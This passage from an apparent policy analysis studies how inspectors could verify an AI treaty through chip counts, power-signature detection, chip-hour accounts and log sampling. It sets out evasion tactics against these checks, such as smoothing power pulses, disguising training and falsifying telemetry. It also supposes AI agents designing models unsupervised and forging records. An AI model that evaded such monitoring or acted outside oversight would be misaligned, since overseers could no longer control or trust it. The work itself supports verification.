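Inspectors who count chips need an equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. An H100 can in principle do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. The estimate here assumes a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is not a measured figure. At that rate, one chip does about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8,000 chips for a year, and a run of 10²⁵ about 800.

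With less time, a cheater needs more chips:

| Size of the forbidden run | Chips needed for a year | For three months | For one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 320 | 950 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 3,200 | 9,500 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 32,000 | 95,000 |

The lower an agreement sets its limit on the size of a run, the more exact the chip inventory has to be. If the agreement banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a count that missed 100 chips would do little harm. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty, the same 100 chips could complete a banned run within a year, and about 320 could do so in the 90 days that the draft allows between register updates.

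The assumption about chip speed matters too, because a cheater whose chips ran at their full theoretical speed would need only 40 percent as many. Newer chips also do more work each, so a register that only counted chips would soon be misleading. The IAEA has a similar problem with uranium and sometimes measures it in "effective kilograms", which multiply the weight of uranium by the square of its enrichment. A kilogram enriched to 60 percent counts as 0.36 effective kilograms, and one enriched to 5 percent as 0.0025. Inspectors could similarly count chips by the work they can do, perhaps in H100 equivalents.

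Better algorithms would shrink the significant quantity further. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 800 chips a year to train would take about 270 a year later and 90 the year after that. The parties would have to revise the figure regularly, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now.

### How often to count

If 8,000 chips disappeared the day after a count, they could be used for at most a quarter of a 10²⁶ run before a quarterly count revealed the loss, whereas yearly counts would leave enough time to finish the run. Three months therefore looks like a reasonable interval for a limit of that size, provided inspectors would notice a much larger loss sooner. A host could hardly remove 95,000 chips for a month without leaving several large halls empty.

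But an operator can save the weights, switch off the chips and resume the training run later from the same point. A host could take 8,000 chips away, bring them back for one week in every thirteen so that each quarterly count balanced, and finish the run in about 13 months. This is the same trick as borrowing nuclear material for an inspection, but it works better with chips because the stolen computing time adds up. To prevent it, inspectors would need seals or cameras between counts, or visits on dates the host could not predict.

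Losing access for as long as the IAEA has lost it in Iran would be worse still. Returning inspectors could probably recount the chips quickly, because every chip would still have its number, but they could not find out what the chips had done in the meantime. Over 17 months, 8,000 chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶.

### Taking the inventory

The host would first give inspectors a register of the serial number, type and exact position of every AI chip. It would also supply the building's plans, and inspectors would walk through the building looking for halls, doors or power lines that the plans left out. Each site could then have its own balance of chips. If a data center began a quarter with 100,000 chips, received 5,000 and scrapped 3,000, it should have 102,000. If inspectors counted only 101,200, the missing 800 would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP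 training run in a year.

Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 800 of the 100,000 entries in a register were false, with empty slots or dummy cards where the chips should be, an inspector who checked 290 positions at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. With 28 checks, the chance would be 20 percent, the IAEA's "low" level. If the same 800 false entries were scattered among a million chips at many sites, inspectors would need about 2,900 checks for a 90 percent chance, which still seems manageable.

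A serial number on a label proves little, because anyone can print a label. Inspectors could open the server, compare the card with a photograph from the manufacturer, and have the chip run a short test calculation that a dummy could not finish in time. They would have to choose which slots to check and reach them within minutes, before anyone could move a real chip into an empty slot.

After the count, inspectors could seal the servers and put cameras in the aisles, so the next team would only have to check the seals and a smaller sample. Repairs would make this tedious, because replacing a failed chip would break a seal. Someone would have to record the old and new chips and apply a fresh seal, ideally with an inspector or a camera present. Combined with monitoring at the gates, these records would let inspectors explain most differences between two counts.

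Supplier records provide an independent check. When nuclear material moves between two plants, the IAEA compares what the sender says it shipped with what the receiver says arrived. Chip inspectors could do the same with lists from the chip factory, the server makers and the data center. Scher and Thiergart would start the account either by collecting declarations and inspecting existing sites or by watching the factories, and would then keep every known chip under observation.

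### Easier than plutonium, except for the old stock

Chips would suit the IAEA's method well in several ways. They are separate items, so a correct count in a well-run data center has no measurement error, whereas the 1 percent error at Rokkasho is enough to hide ten bombs' worth of plutonium. Few companies can make advanced chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a missing batch becomes less useful over time, though better algorithms partly offset this.

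The first term in the equation, the opening stock, is hard to establish because no register covers the chips already sold. Suppose a country had a million AI chips when an agreement began, and its sales and customs records were wrong by 1 percent. Ten thousand chips might then be unaccounted for, enough to do a 10²⁶-operation training run in less than ten months. Even a perfect count of the chips in every declared data center would not reduce that uncertainty.

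Smuggling can also leave chips uncounted. A manufacturer's and a buyer's records may both accurately show that 2,000 chips went to a legitimate buyer in a third country, but that buyer could then resell them to somebody who never declares them. To detect this, officials would have to track every chip to where it runs, including in countries that had not signed the agreement.

Distributed training makes small gaps in chip counts more serious. Twenty data centers might each lose 400 chips, for a total of 8,000, and each site manager could blame a bookkeeping error. The IAEA would see this as a reason to evaluate the state as a whole, and chip inspectors would also have to add up the discrepancies across all sites. Scher and Thiergart mention that groups of around 5,000 chips might train a model together, and conclude that an agreement may need to monitor quite small data centers.

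Even a perfect inventory would leave open what the registered chips were computing, which inspectors would need chip-hour accounts to check.

### Chips that nobody declared

An undeclared data center would be the AI counterpart to Iraq's secret enrichment work. Scher and Thiergart would look mainly for chips rather than buildings, because a cheater can spread the work over many sites. Their approach depends on a roughly accurate initial count of chips.

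Satellites can help at the largest scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts look for large, flat-roofed halls, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and cooling equipment with visible fans. Its two case studies, in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, found differences between companies' announcements and the images. Such comparisons would help detect false declarations about known sites.

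But satellites can't see chips through a roof, and the study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centers may sit inside ordinary buildings in cities. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 38,000 of them, enough to do a 10²⁶ run in two and a half months. Doing the same run in a year would take 8,000 chips, which would draw only about 10 megawatts.

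A chip version of the Additional Protocol would therefore have to cover more than chips. Governments could report sales of the fast networking equipment that joins thousands of chips together, large new electricity connections and exports of chipmaking machines. Inspectors could also ask to enter buildings that were on no register. A mismatch would give them somewhere to look, such as a warehouse with a 10-megawatt power supply and no obvious use. But the 800 chips that could do a 10²⁵ run in a year would need only about 1 megawatt, which many ordinary factories use. Finding those chips would depend almost entirely on sales records and insiders willing to talk.

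## What inspectors could establish about a training run

An inventory shows how many AI chips a site has, but most proposed rules concern what the chips compute. How much inspectors can learn about that depends on how close they get. From outside the building, they could watch its power supply, heat and deliveries. Inside the data hall, they could check the cabling, the network traffic and the power that each rack of servers draws. If they worked inside the developer's systems, they could read job logs and code and question the staff.

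The table rates how confident inspectors could be in six claims. Each column adds to the access in the columns before it. The ratings are judgments that assume the host may be a government trying to cheat and that monitoring equipment now in development will work.

| Claim | Beside the building | In the data hall | Inside the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chips are off | High | High | High |
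| An inference-only site isn't hosting large-scale training | Medium | High | High |
| A site that may do some training hasn't done a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Low | Medium to high | High |
| The same site hasn't done a 10²⁴ FLOP run, including post-training | None | Low | Low to medium |
| The company tested the model it uses | None | Low | High |
| People supervise the AI systems that do research | None | None | Low |

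### Beside the building

From outside, inspectors can confirm a shutdown and set an upper limit on how much computing a small site could have done. If a building full of H100s never draws more than 10 megawatts, it can be running only about 8,000 chips, which would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, too little to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time. The limit would be higher for newer chips, which do more computing per watt. A site that draws 130 megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, could finish such a run in about a month, so inspectors there need some way to tell training from inference.

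When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at high power and then slow down together to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. A meter on the main power cable might therefore show training as a regular pulse.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to find that pulse. Its timing drifts when chips overheat or network links clog, so they used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. On simulated data, the software caught at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without it. A simpler test that looked for a steady pulse caught 98 percent when the timing didn't drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The measurements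 would require only a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Only one of the eight methods tested for hiding the pulse worked well, which was to vary sharply how much work the chips did in each cycle. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, although over a whole day the software still caught 87 percent of such runs. In a small test, the method also increased the computation the model needed to reach the same quality by 93 percent. That would be a heavy burden for a company, but a government with spare chips might accept it.

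Kimpson and colleagues trained a real, small model to measure the harm to learning, but their detection rates come from simulated power readings, because companies keep measurements of whole data centers private. Some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of documents, may also have a regular cycle and trigger a false alarm. A host could install batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the pulse without slowing the training. The host might have an innocent reason to do this, since power companies dislike large swings in demand. Inspectors would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries, probably inside the building.

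For a treaty, the biggest limitation is that inspectors can detect training from the pulse in a site's power draw but can't tell how large the run is. If a site may train small models, inspectors can't tell whether a particular run will stop below the limit. Adding up the site's total energy use doesn't solve this, because Kimpson and colleagues say it puts only a weak bound on the computation of a host who is trying to cheat. Monitoring the power supply would therefore be most useful at sites that the host has declared for inference only.

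### In the data hall: the chip-hour account

Inspectors inside the data hall can try to account for everything the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how an operator could use this to prove that it hasn't done a forbidden run, by showing what its chips did instead until the declared work adds up to the site's whole capacity.

Inspectors can measure a site's computing in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The host records what each chip did in every hour, including repairs and idle time. Inspectors test a random sample of these entries and subtract the chip-hours they can confirm from the total. The host could have used the remaining chip-hours for something other than what it recorded, so inspectors compare them with the smallest run the agreement forbids.

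If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the chip-counting estimates, the site does about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours, the host still has the equivalent of 5,000 unwatched chips, or the whole site for 72 minutes a day.

| Share of chip-hours accounted for | Time to hide a 10²⁶ run | Time to hide a 10²⁵ run | Time to hide a 10²⁴ run |
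|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 95 percent | 580 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| 99 percent | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 99.9 percent | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

If inspectors could account for 95 percent of a facility's chip-hours, a hidden 10²⁶ run would be so slow that the model would probably be obsolete before training finished, but a 10²⁴ run could still be hidden every six days. To stretch that smaller run to a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.92 percent of the chip-hours. That would leave a margin of about 1,900 chip-hours a day, and a single job that crashed after an hour on 2,000 chips would use all of it.

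Chip-hour accounting therefore bounds large pre-training runs well but not post-training and research experiments, because these can be much smaller. MIRI's draft treaty would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, which the unexplained 5 percent could supply in 14 hours.

Even the reassuring figure for large runs applies only to a single site. Ten such sites, each with 5 percent unexplained, could together do 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days if the developer could spread the training across them.

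The account also records hours rather than operations, and a chip running inference often has spare capacity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this by running training as a second process alongside inference on the same chip. A host could do the same to train a model while truthfully declaring every chip-hour as inference. Inspectors therefore need ways to check what ran during the declared hours.

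### Re-running samples of the work

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training run. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed rules for monitoring large training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes his suggestion that developers keep "training transcripts", which include snapshots of the model's weights at different stages. Scher and Thiergart cite Shavit, along with Baker and colleagues, for the idea of re-running part of the declared work in a mutually trusted data center.

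The developer saves a snapshot at regular intervals during training and immediately gives the inspecting party cryptographic commitments to the snapshot, code and data, so that nobody can change the record later. After the run, inspectors pick some intervals at random. For each one, the host brings the starting snapshot, code and data to the trusted data center, where computers repeat that stretch of training. If they reproduce the next snapshot, the declared work leads from one snapshot to the other.

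Repeating the training computation shows how many chip-hours it takes, which makes it harder for the host to exaggerate the size of one job to hide chip-hours spent on another. Inspectors would also need to check that the run began with random weights, because otherwise the developer might have started from a model it had already trained in secret.

Suppose a run used 20,000 chips for 30 days and saved a snapshot every hour, giving 720 intervals. If a tenth of them were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Each check would take a trusted data center with 1,000 chips about 20 hours, so 30 checks would keep it busy for 25 days. This is feasible for one large run, but checking thousands of small experiments would mean setting up a different program and dataset each time, and the host would have to save the materials for all of them.

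Inference is easier to re-run than training because each answer is a short, separate piece of work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a safeguard against a tampered replay computer. Trusted equipment would send the computer only the inputs and withhold the host's claimed answer, so the computer couldn't produce a match without doing the work. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software later, so a cheater would have to anticipate what that software might detect.

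Re-running answers would also help inspectors check the company's claim that it is using the model it tested. Inspectors could randomly sample answers that customers had received and try to reproduce them with the tested weights. If the answers didn't match, the company would have to explain which model had produced the originals.

Training is harder to capture than inference. For inference, network taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips and record the text going in and out. A training run may spread over a whole cluster, so inspectors would have to put taps around all of it or tap the much faster links between the chips and the storage system where the snapshots go.

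Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and judge that checking for large runs looks difficult overall. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to solve problems such as detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

Re-running a declared job is more useful when inspectors also measure power. A power reading alone leaves much room for argument about how efficiently the chips were working. If inspectors repeat the job and measure how much power it needs, they can look for power use beyond that amount. Kimpson reports from earlier work with Baker and Graham that this puts a much tighter limit on hidden computation.

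### Slow links between groups of chips

Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical, so that inspectors have less to find out. Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limit would do this by slowing the links between groups of about 128 chips.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each group of chips has an outside link of one gigabit a second. A group that writes 100,000 short pieces of text a second, at a few bytes each, uses less than 1 percent of the link. But if several groups together train a model with a trillion weights in the usual way, each has to send corrections for all the weights after every training step. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte, which would take more than two hours to send. The chips would work for a few seconds or minutes in each step and then sit idle until the transfer finished.

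Inspectors could check a limit on network bandwidth by tracing cables and inspecting switches, without seeing any code. They would still need seals or cameras to stop the host from adding a faster cable after they left. At a site declared for inference, a verified limit is probably the simplest strong evidence against a large pre-training run.

But each group of 128 chips could still train a model by itself. At the same rate per chip, a group would need 62 years for a 10²⁶ run, about 226 days for 10²⁴ and 23 days for 10²³. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups, so it could run hundreds of small post-training jobs at once. Some post-training consists largely of letting the model attempt problems and scoring the results. The attempts are inference, which the groups can do without exchanging much data.

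New training methods are also making the limit less effective. A developer can let each group train separately and combine the results only occasionally, which needs far less traffic. Links slow enough to prevent this might be too slow for some kinds of inference. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing equipment, but they base this on analysis, not a trial on a working cluster.

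### Power readings from single chips

Inspectors could also put a sensor on each chip, or on a sample of them, and try to identify what the chip is running from the current it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had no examples of. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

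Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, the software learned from examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The most effective disguise hid small weight updates among long stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule that looked for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. However, they designed that rule after seeing the disguise, and a determined cheater would keep looking for new disguises.

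The chip's own sensors offer an easier way to get similar information. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used their readings to identify training with 98 percent accuracy, although detection fell to 43 percent against the best disguise. A more basic problem, Gargiulo and Kulp point out, is that the host controls the software that reports the readings. The host could invent them, or replay readings from a permitted job while the chip did something else. Inspectors can avoid this by using their own probe, but somebody has to install and guard it.

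On an H200 chip, Kimpson recorded the permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognize training, so inspectors wouldn't need to predict how a cheater might disguise training. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training samples, including those disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

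The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm usually sounds whenever the chip does it, so they soon notice the mistake. But if the host secretly runs training during the recording, the check can fail without any sign of trouble. In one experiment, Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm's sensitivity. The check then missed all of the best-hidden training but still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a simple test of the alarm wouldn't have revealed the fault.

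Inspectors would therefore have to be present for the recording and be sure that nothing else was running on the chip. They would also have to come more than once, because in a smaller experiment, software that relied on a recording from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Inspectors would also have to test the alarm with training that closely resembled permitted work.

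An alarm would mean only that the chip had done something the host hadn't declared. The software flagged harmless non-AI programs almost constantly, and also flagged a training job that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, too many to investigate. Inspectors could ignore most of them by reacting only when many chips raised alarms for hours, since a 10²⁴ run would occupy about 2,900 chips for ten days. But a cheater who used fewer chips for longer might then avoid triggering an investigation.

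These results may not carry over to a real data center. Each experiment used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model had only 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector, as a government's would. The field is also small. Both experiments used H200s that Amodo hosts, and Baker and Kulp each co-wrote one of the three power studies and worked together on the RAND paper that recommends such sensors.

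### Inside the developer's systems

Access to logs, code and staff helps most where the physical evidence is already strong. A 10²⁶-operation run would take the whole 100,000-chip site for a month. Someone would have to schedule it, many engineers would have to keep it running, and other teams would complain that they couldn't get any chips. If 5 percent of the site's chip-hours were unaccounted for, an inspector with this access could probably explain most of them.

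With the test records and the weights available to them, inspectors could also settle whether the company had tested the model it was using.

Choussat and Khoja go further, claiming that whole-lab inspection would make it very hard to start an unauthorized run unnoticed. If that were also true of small runs, access to logs would let inspectors detect the ones that chip-hour accounting misses.

Inspectors could handle the volume of records by sampling them. Suppose the average job at the 100,000-chip site uses 1,000 chip-hours, an invented figure. The site would run about 72,000 jobs in 30 days, too many for inspectors to read. A hidden 10²⁴ run would need about 700,000 chip-hours, which the developer could divide into 700 ordinary-looking jobs. Inspectors who examined 500 jobs at random would have a 99 percent chance of opening at least one of the 700. At an hour per job, this would take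 about three people a month.

Inspectors may have trouble recognizing a forbidden job even after opening it, because one piece of a forbidden run may look just like a legitimate experiment, with the same code and the same kind of data. If an inspector recognized such a piece only one time in ten, the chance of catching the run would fall to a little under 40 percent. AI systems that searched all 72,000 jobs for connections might do much better, especially if the pieces had to pass weights from one to the next, but nobody has measured how much better. Outside evaluators have had employee-like access at a US company only since October 2026, so there is little experience with this kind of inspection.

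The records may also be false. The "compute telemetry" that Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to read comes from the host's own software, so it has the weakness that Gargiulo and Kulp describe. Comparing it with the job logs only checks one record the host controls against another. The check becomes much stronger if the inspecting party has its own sensors on some of the chips or can re-run a sample of the jobs. Whole-lab inspection would therefore need some of the instruments its supporters hoped to avoid, at least to catch small runs by a government willing to falsify records.

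Messages and interviews are harder to fake, because the false versions have to agree with what many people remember. But this protection is weaker for smaller projects. A large pre-training run involves hundreds of employees, while a few engineers could carry out a post-training run and discuss it only in person.

AI agents make some of this easier and some of it harder. An agent's work consists largely of text, including its instructions, reasoning, code and results, so it may leave a fuller record than an engineer who solves a problem on a whiteboard. This record helps only while the reasoning remains readable, and Cankaya's list of rules that the United States and China might agree on includes a requirement to keep it readable. But agents could also write months of believable messages and experiment notes for very little money, creating a false record that would otherwise have taken a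 company a large team to produce.

Inspectors could account for every chip-hour and still not know what AI agents did in that time. Suppose a company declares that 5,000 chips spent the month running inference on its coding model, which has passed its tests, and inspectors confirm every hour. The agents may still have spent the month designing the company's next model without supervision. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and argues that inspectors can learn little about it from totals such as FLOP or the share of chips doing training. He wants records detailed enough to identify each individual piece of inference, which inspectors' own AI systems could search inside a sealed room.

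Such a search might find agents writing training code. To find out whether people were supervising them, an inspector could pick 20 changes that an engineer had approved in the past week and ask the engineer what each one did, why the team wanted it and what would have happened if it had failed. An engineer who couldn't answer probably hadn't supervised much. This test is simple and needs no new technology, but an inspector who understood the research well enough to judge the answers could also describe it to someone back home.

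## What inspectors could learn or steal, and how hosts limit it

A host has to protect more than the research an inspector remembers after going home. How much an inspector could take depends on where they work.

### What there is to take

A rival would most want the model weights, but the file is so large that it is hard to send out secretly. If an inspector smuggled in a tiny transmitter that could send a thousand bits a second unnoticed, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to send, while a 100-page description of how the company trained the model would take about 40 minutes. A host can therefore protect the weights mainly by guarding the computers through which a large file could leave.

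Training methods are harder to keep secret. They include the code, the choice of data and the record of failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them. A good engineer could remember the most useful parts.

The host also has to protect its customers' data and information that would help someone attack the site, such as which substation feeds the building or which software schedules the training jobs.

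| | At the gate | In the data hall | Reading the developer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Out of reach | Only by tampering with equipment | Only if the inspector's account can open the weight files |
| Training methods | Out of reach | A little, from the way the chips are connected | Most of them |
| Customers' data | Out of reach | Perhaps customers' names, and more through a badly designed network tap | A lot, unless the host filters the logs |
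| Knowledge useful for sabotage | Deliveries, fences, outside power lines | Cooling, power and cabling | Software versions, job schedules, who can approve what |

The read-only access that Choussat and Khoja propose protects well against direct sabotage because inspectors cannot alter files, but it does little to prevent theft, since anyone who can read a file can also copy it. Under whole-lab inspection, a host would need to give inspectors' accounts no access to the weights and have trusted computers compare the models' fingerprints instead.

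### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The best-documented case of a government spying through an inspectorate comes from Iraq. The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, began work in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It borrowed experts and equipment from governments, including the United States.

Starting in 1993, UNSCOM installed more than 300 cameras at Iraqi arms plants and laboratories. Inspectors at first drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. According to the report, they had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders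 and their troops, and had placed some relays near important points in the military network. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting microwave signals because they travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop.

The intercepted messages were mostly ordinary military traffic. One inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps. UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to listen to Iraqis hiding weapons from inspectors. But Washington also wanted a source that didn't depend on a multinational body. Officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and thought discovery unlikely.

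Several people noticed signs of the eavesdropping. UNSCOM's technical staff detected bursts of radio traffic that coincided with flights by American U-2 spy planes. An Iranian agent in Baghdad reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN offices. British intelligence intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the Americans about it, but got no answer. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the operation that UNSCOM knew about, and Gellman's article on the hidden antennas followed in March.

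Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, a former head of UNSCOM, doubted the story because Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. American spokesmen, who had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, declined to repeat the denial.

It is difficult to say how much the spying harmed the mission. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff in December, just before American and British air strikes. Inspections had therefore stopped before the spying was disclosed, but the disclosures made them harder to restart. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes reports that information from UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for the December strikes, and says such stories may have "fatally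 undermined" the commission's credibility. Its chairman, Richard Butler, already criticized in the Security Council, announced he would not seek another term. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. The spying was only one cause of the gap in inspections, but it helped deprive Washington of the people best placed to correct its mistaken belief in Iraqi weapons programs.

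This case is a problem for supporters of instruments, because the secret channel ran through a device that the host had agreed to. A network tap in an AI data center carries a similar risk, since the other side may have built it and it sits next to valuable traffic. The panel's advice about staff would also be hard to follow, because few people understand frontier AI and a new inspectorate would be tempted to borrow them from the governments that want the secrets.

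### Suspicion under INF and theft from the IAEA

Both governments expected some spying under the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* quoted an American official as saying that on visits "we'll try to see what we shouldn't see." It also repeated a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had supposedly worn adhesive soles to pick up metal filings and learn which alloys the plants used. One expert thought Americans would learn more of use because the Soviet Union was more closed, while another feared the United States would lose more than it gained because it had better technology.

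The US government took precautions against Soviet spying. The director of the FBI chose the inspection agency's first deputy director for counterintelligence. At Magna, the agency and the plant's owner put up a two-mile double fence, nine feet high, and trained every employee in security, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Before the first Soviet team arrived, the US government also rejected eight of the proposed inspectors as suspected spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988). Seven of them would have lived at Magna. Moscow rejected none of the Americans, although the first US inspectors came from a group of Russian experts that included people from sensitive intelligence posts, according to Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*.

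There is little public evidence that INF or START inspectors stole anything important. Successful spying leaves few traces, so the lack of evidence proves little, but neither government found its losses bad enough to end the inspections early.

Iranian lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian claimed in 2025 that guards kept finding microchips in IAEA inspectors' shoes, according to Iran International, though he had an obvious interest in making the allegation. A better-supported case involves a host taking information from inspectors. The IAEA said in 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed its confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

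An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness. Its files might hold the chip registers, building plans and test results of several rival countries, so a third state could learn about all of them by breaking into one office. The agency could reduce the danger by leaving most records at the host's site under joint seal and taking away only its conclusions. But inspectors would then need the host's cooperation to re-examine their evidence in a later dispute.

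### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for hiding some things from inspectors while showing them others. Negotiators needed them because chemical plants have many trade secrets. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, reported a widely shared fear that the convention could cause the greatest loss of confidential information in the history of arms control.

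When one state accuses another of cheating and demands a challenge inspection, the two sides negotiate access room by room. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of a site.

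In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation. It could, for instance, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

These rules would suit an AI data hall. Inspectors there need to see serial numbers, cables and seals, so the host could switch off the screens and cover the storage systems and customers' name plates. If the host also covered a rack of machines that it said had nothing to do with AI, it could show that the whole rack used no more than two kilowatts, too little for more than one working H100. The limit would be different for newer chips. These measures would weaken verification only a little, provided inspectors can measure the power themselves and return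 at random times.

At the developer's offices, managed access would remove much of what inspectors came for, because the convention lets the host log off the computers they would ask it to leave on. Letting inspectors open a random sample of jobs is a compromise. In the earlier example of a forbidden training run hidden in 700 of a site's 72,000 jobs, opening 50 jobs instead of 500 would expose a tenth as much code, but it would cut the inspectors' chance of finding part of the run from 99 percent to about 39 percent.

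An AI treaty would have to change other parts of the chemical rules:

- The host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it into the site, which is long enough for a large data center to finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.
- Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime, but they may not search people or their private cars, where someone could hide AI chips.
- No citizen of the accusing country may join the inspection team. If the United States accused China, the team would have to do without American AI experts as well as Chinese ones.

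No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been tested much more on paper than in a real dispute. Preparations at Shikhany, a Soviet chemical depot, suggest one way they could fail. Before an international team visited, the Soviets painted the walls, repaved the roads and brushed over the ground, which an American official told the Los Angeles Times was done to prevent sampling. Such cleaning may protect a legitimate secret or destroy evidence of a violation, and an inspector who arrives afterward can't tell which.

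### Refusing and escorting inspectors

Hosts can also reduce the risk by refusing particular inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and doesn't have to give a reason. It can later object to an inspector it has accepted, but it can't remove anyone from a team once it knows the team is on its way. If refusals leave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons short of inspectors, its director-general can take the matter to the Executive Council.

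Iran has shown how a host can use this right to weaken inspections without openly ending them. In September 2023 it barred several IAEA inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. Together with an earlier refusal, this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the move a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

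AI inspections would be easier to obstruct by rejecting inspectors, because there are fewer candidates. A host could plausibly call every former employee of a rival's AI company a security risk, and it would often be right. One remedy would be a quota that let each side refuse, say, one name in ten without explanation. This would force the host to save its refusals for the people it really feared. Washington's rejection of eight Soviet inspectors would have fit within such a limit, since Moscow submitted three lists of 200 names each, some of them repeated.

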